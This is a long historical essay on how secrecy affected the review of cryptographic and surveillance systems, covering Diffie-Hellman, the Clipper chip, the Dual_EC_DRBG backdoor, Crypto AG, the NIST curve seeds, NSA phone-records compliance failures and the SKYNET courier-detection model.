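Two people who want to use DES must first share a key, which is difficult if they have never met. In a 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. Diffie later wrote that wondering what the NSA might be doing with DES had led him to think about ciphers with trap doors, and perhaps ultimately about public-key cryptography. If so, the agency's secrecy helped lead to the discovery that most weakened its position.

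To see how the method works with small numbers, suppose two people openly agree to use the number 3 and to keep only remainders after dividing by 17. One secretly chooses 4 and announces the remainder of 3⁴, which is 13. The other secretly chooses 7 and announces the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first person then raises 11 to the power 4, and the second raises 13 to the power 7. Both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has heard 3, 17, 13 and 11, and needs to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13. That is easy here, but for numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem.

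GCHQ already had the method. In a secret report of January 1970, James Ellis of its communications security branch had argued that two people could communicate securely without sharing a key first, but he could not say how. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Three researchers at MIT made essentially the same system famous as RSA in 1977. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found the exchange described above in 1974. GCHQ disclosed all this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

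The secrecy delayed the public less than those dates suggest, because outsiders reinvented both methods within about four years. It may have hurt GCHQ more. The agency did not use the discovery in the 1970s, partly because the arithmetic was too slow for its equipment. Its released papers also do not develop digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and which Diffie and Hellman described from the start. The few people working on the methods at GCHQ had one customer in mind, so they had less reason to look for other uses.

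GCHQ's mathematicians also had less reason for confidence. Williamson admitted in a 1976 paper that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove the method secure, and nobody has proved it since. People trust these systems because thousands of mathematicians have publicly tried to break them for half a century and have learned how large the numbers need to be. GCHQ could not have obtained that kind of evidence internally.

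### The Clipper chip

Once strong encryption was available to everyone, the US government tried to offer a version that the police could still decrypt. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, meant mainly for telephones. Each chip had its own key, split between two government agencies that would give their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it, partly to stop companies from building it into products that lacked police access.

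Critics asked how anybody could trust a secret cipher from the NSA, so the government gave five outside experts access to it. They included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, and Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who later defended Clipper in public. They had weeks to do work that had taken the NSA years, and they relied heavily on the agency's own evaluation, adding some tests. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. Its 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for trying every Skipjack key to become as cheap as trying every DES key was then. They added that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, as Kerckhoffs had demanded of military ciphers.

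The first serious fault to come to light was in the mechanism for police access. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, obtained a prototype card that used the same system, and in 1994 he published a way around that mechanism. Before two devices could communicate, the sender had to transmit a 128-bit block containing the chip's serial number, the encrypted key for that conversation and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip tested the checksum and would not work if it was wrong. This check was meant to stop people from leaving out the block and using Skipjack without police access.

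But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random block has one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze's card could test a block in about 38 thousandths of a second, so it would find an acceptable fake in about 42 minutes on average. The fake satisfied the receiving chip but contained nothing that an investigator could use. Blaze needed a device and permission to publish, but he did not need to know how Skipjack worked or how the chip calculated the checksum.

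An NSA official replied that people who wanted to evade wiretaps would choose something simpler, and a 42-minute delay before a telephone call would be a nuisance. The delay mattered less for stored files or electronic mail, and a patient user could prepare fakes in advance. The NSA had good reason to prevent the flaw, which helped criminals and privacy-minded users and hurt the government, but it did not. A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw.

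The cleared experts had not exactly missed the flaw, because their published report covered only the cipher and left the rest of the system for later. Their judgment on the cipher held up. The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and within months Biham, Shamir and their colleague Alex Biryukov found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32. The one-round margin could reflect carelessness or very exact engineering, and the NSA has not published the reasoning that would show which. The five experts had given the public a correct answer in 1993, but the public had no way to confirm it until 1998, when hardly anyone wanted the chip.

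### The generator with two fixed points

Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a computer's random numbers can reconstruct its keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard approving four random number generators. The NSA had championed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was far slower than the other three.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is the set of points whose coordinates x and y satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, counting only remainders after division by a large prime. A fixed rule for adding two of these points gives a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that this multiplication is easy to do and very hard to undo, so elliptic curves have their own version of the discrete logarithm problem.

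The standard fixed two points, P and Q, and did not explain where Q came from. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and releases most of the x-coordinate of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the next s.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference about what would happen if the person who chose the generator's points, P and Q, also knew a number e such that P = eQ. The generator holds back 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities to recover the point sQ. Because P = eQ, multiplying sQ by e gives sP, which contains the next secret number. About 32 bytes of output would be enough to predict everything that followed.

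They did not accuse anyone. To show that somebody had e, they would have had to calculate it from P and Q, a problem nobody can solve. Whoever created the points could have known e without solving that problem, by choosing e first. Public review had found the danger about a year after publication, but could not establish whether anyone had e. Many cryptographers avoided the generator, but NIST left it in the standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in a widely sold software library.

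The missing evidence came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator within days and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The company denied knowingly weakening its product. Cook states as fact that the NSA inserted a back door. That is by far the most likely explanation, but the agency has never admitted it. In 2015 its director of research, Michael Wertheimer, said only that the NSA should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers had found the potential for a trap door, and called its failure to do so regrettable.

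NIST asked outside experts to review how it had let this happen. They reported in July 2014 that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's expertise, and recommended that it hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the agency's advice when necessary. NIST's staff had received the public warning of 2007 but lacked the confidence, or perhaps the will, to act on it against the government's main authority on ciphers.

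A case at Juniper Networks showed that someone other than its maker can take over such a weakness. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q. In 2012 intruders had got into its source code and replaced that number with another, presumably one whose e they knew. The back door already existed, so they only had to change the number to take it over.

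### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption equipment to more than 120 governments during the twentieth century, many of which chose it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories.

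The NSA helped to design many of the machines so that their output looked random but was much easier to break than customers believed. A government could open the case and run statistical tests, but the machine would pass them. Finding the weakness required codebreakers nearly as good as the NSA's, and a country that had them would probably not have been buying ciphers from Switzerland. Customers would have learned more from knowing who owned the company than from any test, but the shareholders' identities were also secret, even from most employees. Some of the company's engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they needed to be and tried to improve them, but managers who knew the secret overruled them.

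Crypto AG's customers had warnings. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he knew nothing. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. The company denied it. Several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The company's customers had included several of America's NATO allies but never the Soviet Union or China, the most important targets.

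Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines, is the clearest case here of secrecy hiding a flaw for decades, and disclosure would certainly have changed what customers did. It is also the least like an ordinary failure of review, because the company's owners wanted the flaw. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993 and had benefited from the weak machines without properly informing the government.

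### The elliptic-curve seeds

After Dual_EC_DRBG, people re-examined other numbers from the NSA. The most important were in a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures. Much of modern cryptography relied on these curves by the time Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for explaining the numbers.

Each of these curves has the equation above, with its own prime number and its own value of b. As far as anyone knows, the curve should be secure for nearly every b, but a dishonest designer might know of a rare weak kind. To rule out a handpicked b, the standard derived it from a hash, a calculation that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backward from a desired result. Anyone could hash the published starting number, or seed, and confirm that the result was b. But the seeds were long, meaningless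 numbers, so an agency that knew of a weak kind of curve could have tried seed after seed until one produced it. A German-led group called Brainpool avoided this doubt in 2005 by taking its seeds from the digits of pi and e.

By then, cryptographers suspected the NSA partly out of habit, and some people used that suspicion for commercial advantage. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in the early 1990s, supporters of the patented RSA system claimed that the agency had put a back door into a rival signature method. Nobody has produced evidence of one. Daniel Bernstein, a prominent skeptic of the curves, also had a competing design. That is a reason to check his argument, but it was a serious one. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from could have aimed for a curve in a small, hypothetical class of weak curves.

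In 2014, Bernstein wrote to the NSA's Jerry Solinas to ask where the seeds had come from, and Solinas answered that they were hashes of a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him as remembering something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor Bob Reiter, who had written the code, could recall the exact words, and they could find no archives. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, offered $12,288 for the missing phrase, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. Amateurs had been guessing sentences about Bob and Jerry.

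No such phrase existed. In October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that comes with many operating systems. Such a generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, and the NSA's programmers had started it from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the seeds with his own version of the program. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the clock read August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 Greenwich time. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tested whether they gave a usable curve, and reached the published seed on the 1,842nd attempt.

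The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and for P-256 the agency passed over an earlier candidate. Valsorda suspects a bug or some quirk in how the program used the generator, but found no explanation that fits. To estimate how much freedom the NSA had to pick a weak curve, he assumes it could use any second in 1997 and 1998, about 63 million in all, and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates after each. That gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰, far fewer than the 2⁷⁰ that Bernstein and Lange's method needed. To find a weak curve in a billion tries, the NSA would have needed a kind of weakness so common that public researchers would probably have found it in the past 25 years.

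Opinions differ on how much harm the doubt did. Cook writes that suspicion slowed adoption of the curves. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, a post for the nonprofit that received the prize money, Robinson (2026) says such doubt "chips away at trust". Anthropic and Valsorda both say that most experts already trusted the curves. Browsers and banks kept using them throughout, so the practical damage was probably small. Valsorda now recommends the curves over Bernstein's, though signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are about to replace both.

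The skeptics were still right to ask. In 2007 an outsider could look up the seed of P-256 and the point Q of Dual_EC_DRBG, but the NSA had supplied both without explanation. The seed had come from a clock, while Q had almost certainly come from somebody who kept the matching secret number. The agency kept quiet about sound work and sabotage alike, as it had about the good S-boxes of DES and the campaign for a shorter key, so outsiders could not tell which was which. By 2014 the insiders who had made the seeds could no longer give them the answer. If the standard had included the name of the generator and five clock readings in 2000, anyone could have checked the seeds.

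## Surveillance databases after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government assembled several surveillance databases in secret and proposed one in public. Outsiders who obtain a cipher can test exactly what insiders approved, but a surveillance database changes constantly, and its faults often lie in how analysts and automatic programs use it. Outsiders can seldom observe that use, partly because a list of suspects has to stay secret.

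### Total Information Awareness

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, publicly proposed a program called Total Information Awareness. It would combine data searches, pattern recognition and software for sharing analysis, as Carlson (2003) explained in *TIA Gets New Name, Old Questions Persist*. People who plan an attack usually have to travel, rent rooms and buy supplies, and DARPA hoped that software could recognize this combination of activities in records that governments and companies already held.

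Critics could find a problem with this screening without seeing any code. Suppose the records cover 300 million people, 3,000 of whom are plotting an attack, and the software classifies 99 percent of both groups correctly. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned senators about such false positives in January 2003. The objection is much weaker if analysts start from a known suspect and look only at that person's contacts.

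Congress ordered DARPA to explain the project. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) listed two issues legislators might examine: whether the technology was feasible, and how DARPA was working with the intelligence and police agencies that might use it. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) followed on May 20. It changed "Total" to "Terrorism" because, The Washington Times (2003) reported, the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that the system would compile dossiers on Americans. In *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), the ACLU and allies from left and right urged Congress to continue its oversight. That July, two senators publicized a plan by the same DARPA office for an online market in which traders could bet on terrorist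 attacks. The head of the office resigned, and in September Congress ended funding for the surveillance program.

The same law exempted a set of foreign intelligence analysis tools, which it described only in a classified annex. It limited their use to operations abroad or against foreigners. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters, under the new names Basketball and Topsail. DARPA's privacy research did not move with them. It had included software to record every search and to hide names from analysts until they had authority to see them.

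The critics had won a real restriction on using the tools against Americans, but they could no longer check whether anyone obeyed it. The government had also dropped the privacy research that might have enforced it. DARPA had needed that research partly to reassure the public, which was no longer necessary once the program was classified. Some oversight continued, because the members of Congress who wrote the annex knew about the transfer, but outside computer scientists and civil liberties groups lost their access. When a secret budget is available, public opposition may have more effect on who can examine a program than on whether it goes ahead.

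While Congress argued about what DARPA might one day do with Americans' records, the NSA was already collecting their phone records in bulk under a secret presidential order.

### The alert list

On May 24, 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took over the authorization of the phone-records program. The records showed which numbers had called which, and when, but not what anyone said. Analysts used them for "contact chaining", which meant starting from a "seed" number and finding its contacts, then the contacts of those numbers, for up to three steps. If each phone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, three steps from one seed would reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 numbers.

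The court allowed analysts to use a number as a seed only if specific facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with particular terrorist organizations. For an American's number, those facts could not consist solely of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Judge Reggie Walton explained why the limit was essential in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* of March 2, 2009. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, which would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had agreed because officials swore that the data were vital and promised to restrict access.

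Every day, however, an automatic process compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism staff. This was simple matching, unlike the machine learning that the agency later tried on phone records. A match could show analysts that a suspicious foreign number had been in contact with a number in the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the list held 17,835 numbers on January 15, 2009, and only 1,935, about 11 percent, had met the court's standard. NSA staff had never assessed some of the other 15,900 and had found that the rest failed the standard.

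The matching broke the court's rules every day, though the NSA had built in a partial safeguard. Only an approved number could set off automatic chaining through the stored records. If an unapproved number produced a match, an analyst had to decide whether it met the standard before going further. The agency reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the program and found none that used an unapproved number as a seed.

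### How the court was misinformed

In August 2006 the NSA told the court that the alert list contained 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones met the standard. It repeated this description in later reports until December 2008. The totals were also wrong. The December report gave a total of 27,090, which was the count of approved numbers in a separate historical table.

An NSA lawyer who misunderstood how the list worked drafted the first report and emailed it to colleagues on August 12, 2006, asking them to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true". Nobody corrected the description of the list. At least five people who were sent the reports knew, or may have known, how it worked, although the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, pointed out that receiving the reports does not show they were familiar with the contents.

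Alexander also blamed a misunderstanding of the term "archived data", to which the court's order restricted access. NSA staff normally used the term for data in the repositories that analysts search, so they concluded that the standard did not apply to incoming records. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Since the NSA decided where and when to store the records, the reading would have let the agency choose when to comply. Walton suspected instead that the NSA had simply handled these records like its other intelligence, to which the court's restrictions did not apply.

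On January 28, 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked why none of the program's oversight offices had found the problem. Alexander's answers, attached to the Justice Department's memorandum, show that each office had reviewed something other than the list's contents.

| Overseer | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Surveillance court | The NSA's written reports, which repeated the wrong description |
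| Justice Department lawyers | At least eight earlier oversight sessions, with no sign that anyone raised the unapproved numbers |
| NSA general counsel's office | Its own reading of "archived data", under which it approved the procedures in May 2006 |
| NSA inspector general | Messages from program staff indicating that the numbers on the list met the standard |
| NSA signals intelligence compliance office | Spot checks of analysts' searches, starting in August 2008 |

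The inspector general's office had nearly found the problem. In April 2006, before the first order, it suggested that the order spell out the alert process, but program staff did not adopt the suggestion. Later that year, it studied the program's controls but focused on searches of the stored data because staff had assured it that the list was in order.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the discrepancy on January 9, 2009, when an NSA employee described the alert process to them. They asked the agency to confirm their understanding by email and notified the court six days later. On this basis, the government argued that it had found and reported the errors itself, and that nobody had deliberately broken the rules or deceived the court. The evidence mostly supports this, since a lawyer who planned to mislead a judge would be unlikely to have asked colleagues to check the draft for accuracy.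 But the people who found the error worked for a different department from those who made it, and the NSA's own overseers had missed it for more than two and a half years.

### No single person

Alexander also explained to the court that "from a technical standpoint, there was no single person who had a complete ..." of the system. Courthouse News reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that had built the DES-cracking machine, later called this a "breathtaking admission" and blamed both complexity and compartments. Alexander did not mention compartments, and many large commercial systems are also too complex for one engineer to understand. The more serious problem was that the NSA had been certifying the system's behavior to a court without first assembling what its various experts knew.

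The agency's knowledge was still incomplete when the Justice Department filed its memorandum on February 17, arguing that the court did not need to take further action. The next day, NSA staff determined that a second automatic tool had also been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the phone records, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to acknowledge opening the phone records, but two analysts made 280 more improper searches between December 2008 and January 2009. The first attempt to repair the alert list also failed, because engineers loaded the wrong list, and the NSA shut down the alert process on January 24.

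Walton concluded that the restrictions had "never functioned effectively" and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying. He did not accept new software as proof that the problem was fixed. In another case before the court, the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since the site using it opened six months earlier. Walton let the NSA keep collecting phone records but barred analysts from searching them without the court's approval in each case, except to protect against an imminent threat to life.

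The NSA then reviewed the whole system, covering 248 sub-components and 93 requirements, and found nine new areas of concern. In June 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, the government also told the court that the NSA had put some search results into a database open to other intelligence agencies. The court restored the NSA's regular access that September.

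Walton had a clearance and the power to stop the program, and he was willing to use that power once he knew the facts. But his court missed the fault for almost two years and eight months because it knew the alert list only from the NSA's description. An overseer with a clearance is a weak check if it learns about a program only from the people who run it, because it will repeat their honest mistakes. An engineer could have exposed the fault in any month from May 2006 on by comparing the alert list with the table of approved numbers. The court had no such engineer, though Congress later allowed it to call on technical advisers.

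### What publicity changed

The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked. The government released Walton's order on September 10, 2013, during a FOIA lawsuit, according to the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013). The release came more than seven years after the fault began and more than four and a half years after insiders reported it.

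Earlier publicity probably would not have revealed the fault in the alert list. Outsiders could not have compared the two lists of numbers, which the NSA had good reason to keep secret. If they had been able to read the court's order, they might have noticed that "archived data" was ambiguous, but they would not have learned what the agency's computers were doing with the records.

Publicity mattered more to the broader questions of whether the program was useful and whether it was legal. In March 2009 Walton had asked the government to justify the program after almost three years. Officials cited 2,549 phone numbers they had passed on as leads and three preliminary FBI investigations that had resulted. Walton did not find the mere opening of an investigation very significant, but the court continued to approve the collection. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board,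 whose members have clearances, published a review that found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. For seven years judges had approved the program after hearing only from the government. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard arguments from both sides and ruled that the law had never authorized bulk collection, and Congress voted that June to end it.

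### The deletion of 2018

The replacement was supposed to be much narrower. Landau and Lubin (2020) explain in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the 2015 law required the NSA to obtain records from phone companies under court orders and in strictly limited ways. The companies kept the records and searched them for the phone numbers listed in an order. The NSA could then request the contacts of the numbers found in that search.

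On June 28, 2018, the NSA (2018) announced that it had begun deleting every call record it had acquired under the new system. Its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" several months earlier, and the agency had no authority to receive some of the records. It could not separate those from the rest. The deletion covered more than 685 million records, according to Firstpost's *NSA is deleting more than 685 million call records obtained since 2015*.

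The two-step design spread a small error. An NSA official told The New York Times that at least one phone company had sent the agency a mix of accurate and inaccurate records. The NSA then took numbers from those records and asked the companies for the numbers' contacts. If a number in the first batch was wrong, the second batch contained the calls of people with no connection to the suspect. The analysts could not tell from the records which ones had come from a wrong number.

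Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called this a "startling failure" in carrying out the law. The EFF (2018) saw a pattern of the NSA blaming its violations on technical problems supposedly beyond its control. That criticism is stronger for the alert list, which the NSA designed, than for bad data from a phone company, though the agency was still responsible for checking the data it received. The new system started at the end of November 2015, so the NSA collected records for about two and a half years before deciding it could use none of them.

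The NSA said in June 2018 that it had dealt with the root cause of the unauthorized records it was receiving, but more arrived that October. The agency stopped using the program in early 2019. In February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one led it to open an investigation. The board found no sign that officials had intentionally sought records they knew the law prohibited, which supports the government's account of its mistakes. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

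The open debate of 2013 to 2015 did not prevent a new technical failure, and the NSA's own analysts were again better placed than outsiders to notice it. But this time the agency publicly announced the deletion about five weeks after it began, and a board with access to secret material then published the program's cost and results. The earlier program had run for more than a decade before the public could read a similar account.

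### Trailblazer and the people who complained

Another NSA case shows that an overseer with a security clearance can find faults that a program's managers do not concede. In fiscal year 2000, the agency began Trailblazer, a large program to collect and analyze intelligence from digital networks. Contractors were to build most of it from commercial technology, and the NSA planned to have the first working version in 2009. A small team inside the agency had built a cheaper system, ThinThread, to do some of the same work.

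In September 2002, three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House intelligence committee, joined them. They alleged that the NSA was wasting money on its Trailblazer program and had ignored a solution it already had. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the inspector general's auditors.

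For the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), auditors spent just over a year reading documents and interviewing NSA staff and contractors. They explained in the report that they had often combined several sources to support a finding. Many interviewees asked not to be named because they feared reprisal by management. Unlike the surveillance court, the auditors had informants who told them where to look, and they did not have to accept the managers' description.

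*A Whistleblowing Precedent* (Government Executive, 2011) quotes a finding that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the intelligence available from digital networks. The NSA had already heard similar criticism in July 2001, when a study requested by the House intelligence committee found that Trailblazer was poorly executed and too expensive.

The NSA's managers rejected two of the six recommendations in the inspector general's audit of Trailblazer, accepted the other four only in part, and complained that a draft contained wrong or misleading information. The director expressed confidence in the agency's course, saying that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation. The inspector general could make recommendations but could not order the NSA to change the program. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. Press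 reports put its spending on the program at more than $1 billion.

The public first saw the audit in June 2011, when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a copy under FOIA. The government had blacked out most of the technical findings. One assessment described in the audit found no technical issues that would prevent ThinThread from doing something, but the government redacted what that was. Outsiders can therefore confirm that auditors criticized Trailblazer, but not that ThinThread would have been a good replacement. ThinThread's designers had the most reason to exaggerate that part of the complaint.

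An open program might not have avoided the waste either. Congress and the press closely followed the troubles of the FBI's Virtual Case File, but the software project still cost about $170 million before the FBI abandoned it in 2005. Publicity might still have ended Trailblazer sooner, since its managers would have had to answer the 2001 study in public.

The people who complained came under criminal investigation. In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark while investigating who had told The New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors charged none of the four. In 2010 they charged Drake, who had spoken to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste at the agency, with ten felonies, including five under the Espionage Act. He faced up to 35 years in prison. According to POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations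 of Waste*, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected to his help with the audit. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges in June 2011, when Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. He received a year of probation and community service.

Drake had used the official channel first, and the auditors had agreed with much of what he told them. In 2016 John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues there had helped expose Drake to prosecutors. Edward Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. Snowden took his documents to journalists, and the leak led to the release of the court orders about the alert list.

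## Machine learning in intelligence agencies, 2012 to 2024

The NSA's alert list could only match phone numbers that people had already put on it. By 2012 the agency was also testing whether software could find suspects nobody had noticed, by learning how known suspects used their phones. Outsiders can judge one of these experiments in some detail because Edward Snowden copied slides describing it, which The Intercept (2015) published in May.

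### SKYNET

The program, which shared its name with the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, was meant to find the couriers who carried messages for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. Leaders in hiding avoided telephones, but their couriers still used them. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier.

Phone companies record the calls a phone makes and receives and the towers it connects to. The NSA was obtaining such records from Pakistan's main phone companies. The SKYNET analysts looked for strangers who traveled and used their phones as couriers did, rather than following calls from a suspect's number, a method called contact chaining. NSA's *SKYNET*, a presentation from June 2012, describes scanning about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, with 80 measurements of each phone's behavior. A second presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists some of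 the signs that interested the analysts, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, and trips between Peshawar and Lahore.

The analysts had only seven examples. Each was a phone number paired with a SIM card, and one courier could have used several of these pairs. The analysts first averaged the examples' measurements and scored every other phone by its similarity to the average. Even with all the measurements, a cutoff that caught half of the couriers' phones also flagged 20 percent of ordinary ones.

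A random forest, which is made up of many decision trees, did much better. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone visited more than a certain number of towers. The computer builds each tree from a random selection of phones and measurements, and picks the questions that best separate couriers from everyone else. One tree may rely on a coincidence in its data, but the others use different data, so combining their answers cancels some of the mistakes. Combining trees works less well with seven couriers, because all the trees have to learn from the same few people.

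The analysts tested the random forest by leaving out each of the seven pairs in turn, training it on the other six and on ordinary phones, and checking how highly it scored the missing pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. At a setting that caught half of the couriers' phones, the forest flagged 0.18 percent of the random ones.

To find more training examples, the analysts then searched NSA reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these numbers added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. Results got slightly worse on another measure, which depends mainly on whether the model puts a courier at the very top of its list.

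### What the error rates mean

Even a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent would have flagged 99,000 innocent phones out of 55 million, and the better model would still have flagged 4,400. No outsider knows how many couriers there were, so no outsider can work out how many of the flagged phones belonged to them. The table assumes that the models caught half of the couriers, as they did in the test.

| Assumed couriers' phones among 55 million | Couriers' phones flagged | Real couriers among flagged phones, first model | Real couriers among flagged phones, better model |
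|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 1,981 | 1 in 89 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 199 | About 1 in 10 |

A thousand couriers seems far too many for a handful of leaders in hiding, so the first row is probably closer to the truth. The same arithmetic had been a reason to doubt Total Information Awareness a decade earlier.

The estimates are also less certain than they appear, because they depend on small numbers of phones. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones. Another random sample could easily have produced anywhere from four to fourteen, implying between 2,200 and 7,700 false matches among the 55 million. And with only seven couriers' phones, the setting that catches half of them depends largely on the score of the middle-ranked phone.

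However, the analysts did not have to act on every match. They ranked the phones and examined the top of the list. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". It shows that the model could find the sort of people who interested the NSA, but not that it could find couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist".

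The highest-scoring phone that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about Zaidan labels him a member of Al Qaeda and gives his terrorist watch list number. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once and had received tapes from him for broadcast. Zaidan denied belonging to Al Qaeda, and in a later interview with The Intercept he called the monitoring of journalists "absolutely immoral and unethical". The NSA would not explain the label. Zaidan already had a watch list number, so somebody had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone.

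The researcher Ronja Kniep argues in about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* that this was not a mistake by the software, because couriers and investigative reporters both travel more than most Pakistanis and are careful about how they communicate. That seems right, since the model had learned to recognize a way of traveling, and phone records do not contain the reason for a trip. More examples of couriers would not have fixed this. A journalist who heard the method described could have pointed out the problem without seeing any error rates.

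### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, assessed the slides for the technology site Ars Technica in 2016. SC Magazine reports that Ball thought random forests a good method but considered the NSA's training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and its testing inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records to train and test the model. A model can score well on its training records by memorizing them.

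The NSA's analysts partly guarded against this by leaving each courier's phone out of the training data before testing the model on it. But if one courier used two of the seven pairs, the model could have learned his habits from the first pair and recognized them in the second. It is also unclear from the slides whether the analysts trained the model on the same ordinary phones they used to count false alarms. If they did, the false alarm rate for phones the model had never processed would be higher than 0.18 percent.

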